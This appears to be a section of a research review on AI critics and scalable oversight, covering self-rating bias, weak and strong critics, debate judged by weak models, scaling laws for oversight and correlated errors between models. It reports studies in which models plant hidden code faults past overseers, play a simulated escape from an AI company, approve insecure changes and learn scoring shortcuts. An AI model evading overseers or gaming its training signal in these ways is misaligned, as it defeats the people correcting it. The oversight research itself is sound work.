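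When the model rated its fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in a later reply and to 89% in the same reply, mainly because failing fixes got higher ratings. In a test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a dangerous change.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. Developers can avoid most of this bias by giving the critic the answer in a new conversation. They should also test the critic on answers it has just written, because Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when models rated work written by others.

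A model that checks its own answer in a new conversation still lacks any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new conversation and without being told which model had written the answer. Models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

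*AudioProcessBench* (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning about sound recordings. Most of the stronger critics were worse at checking their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, though two models were better at checking their own. Self-checking therefore seems to suffer both from a problem caused by the conversation, which is easy to fix, and from a separate one caused by what the model knows.

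### What a weaker critic can do

A weaker critic can help by suggesting where to look, even if it could not have written the answer itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model criticised a larger one's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. The small model solved 40% of the problems on its own. The larger model solved 71.7% on its first attempt and 75% after using the critiques to revise its answers, a gain of two problems.

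Some of the gain in such experiments may come from a second try, since the comparison group did not revise its answers. Another test with a different pair of models supports this explanation on one task but not on another. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. The "worst" critiques were, where available, ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Task | No critique or revision | Weak model's critiques | Worst critiques |
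|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

On instruction-following tasks, most of the improvement remained with even the worst critiques, so revising probably mattered more than what the critique said. On science questions, however, the worst critiques eliminated the improvement.

The strong model in these experiments could turn a vague hint into a correction, but a rater may not be able to. For example, a rater who is told to "check the boundary case" but can't work it out needs a critique that explains what goes wrong there.

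Weak checkers also tend to approve too much. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the three best small judges' mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. A rater who trusts an answer because the critic raised no objection would be exposed to this kind of mistake.

The capability of the model being checked matters as well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without seeing the correct answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model often contradicted itself, whereas the strong model was more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion.

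### What a stronger critic adds

A better critic usually finds more flaws in the same answers. In the test on faulty open-source changes, for example, Claude Opus 5 found more than Opus 4.6. But the benefit of a better critic can shrink when the model it checks improves too.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers. GPT-4o's advantage was smaller on very easy and very hard problems and when the answers came from strong models. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. One reason is that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. In 39% of the cases where checkers wrongly rejected a correct answer in the hard set, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

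The same 15 models wrote and checked the answers, so no checker was stronger than the strongest writer. The study therefore cannot show how well a much stronger critic would check a strong model's answers. It also measured verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", whereas a critique that names the faulty step might help a rater more.

A stronger critic need not use more computing power than the model it checks, since OpenAI's code reviewer found many known bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code.

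### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Raters will not become more capable along with the models, so researchers have used weak models as stand-ins for people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides of a question before four different judge models. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were:

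| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The researchers think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only slightly. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Training on those verdicts would risk reinforcing the adviser's mistakes.

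AI judges are an imperfect substitute for human raters when measuring how much assistance improves accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and AI judges, although people were more accurate throughout. A single adviser raised people's accuracy by 18 points but AI judges' by only 6, from 48% to 54%.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving or defeating it. They gave each model a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

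*P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))*

They then plotted these ratings against general capability, also measured on the Elo scale. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game where the opponent hides a fault in a program, capability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

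From these trends, the researchers estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the more capable model would win about 91% of direct comparisons, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|
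| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure may be less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The low figure for code also needs careful interpretation, because more capable models won more often by planting more faults that worked as intended. Once a fault worked, a more capable model was no more likely to get it past the overseer. Engels and colleagues add that many of the faults would be obvious to people. No human raters took part, so the games are at best a rough guide to how well a critic would help them.

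### Why shared errors matter

A critic may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, even when the two are different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If a critic checks an answer by solving the problem itself, it will approve any wrong answer that both models reach.

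More accurate models will agree more simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to correct for this. A standard measure, error consistency, does so as follows:

*(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, their error consistency is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67.

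*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Judge models also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

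An invented example shows why this matters for a rater. Of 100 flawed answers, 60 contain slips that the policy could have recognised and 40 contain errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. A rater working alone catches 70% of the slips but only 20% of the knowledge errors. Two critics have equal recall, but one shares the policy's knowledge gaps. The example assumes that the rater accepts every valid critique and that, within each kind of error, the rater's misses are independent of the critic's.

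| | Independent critic | Critic with the policy's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Slips caught by the critic, out of 60 | 36 | 54 |
| Knowledge errors caught by the critic, out of 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Critic's recall | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed answers missed by both critic and rater | 20 | 29 |
| Knowledge errors among those | 13 | 27 |

The independent critic leaves fewer flawed answers undetected because it catches more of the errors that the rater misses. The difference would grow during training. If the policy learned to avoid 50 of the 60 slips, the independent critic's recall would stay at 60%, while the other critic's would fall to 30%.

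Evidence from 2026 on how much current models share errors is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Independent errors would also overlap little. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number that either made, two independent checkers would overlap by 8% if each were wrong 15% of the time, and by 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

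*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. But some of these "errors" may reflect unstated conventions or disagreements among the human raters who supplied the gold labels.

A critic from another model family is still a sensible choice. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues that found checking across families particularly effective. Developers can test this by measuring each critic's recall on flawed answers that raters have approved.

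### Training a critic for a particular policy

Reinforcement learning can improve a small critic, but the reward determines what the critic learns. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter critic to find misread data in answers from a model twice its size. The critic first learned from a stronger model's examples, and reinforcement learning then rewarded verdicts that matched verified labels. A small critic trained this way might learn to miss some of the same errors as the stronger model.

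*TraceForge* (2026) describes a failure on the related task of distinguishing real reasoning from a model's imitations. A critic smaller than the imitating model soon learned shortcuts. It scored well on held-out examples but gave the imitating model nothing useful to learn from, so the team switched to a critic at least as large. A critic may therefore score well on tests without having learned the intended distinction.

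Other training improves how a model responds to criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy after receiving critical feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. Four other training methods reached at most 41.7%. The model became better at deciding when to change its answer, which is a different skill from finding a flaw for a rater.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for one policy and keeps updating it as that policy improves. Updating the critic might avoid the problem in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, where critics that did not learn during the run brought no benefit. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the policy follows its advice, and the revision improves that part of the answer. But the critic earns nothing for pointing out a flaw that the policy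 cannot fix, even though a rater would need to know about it.
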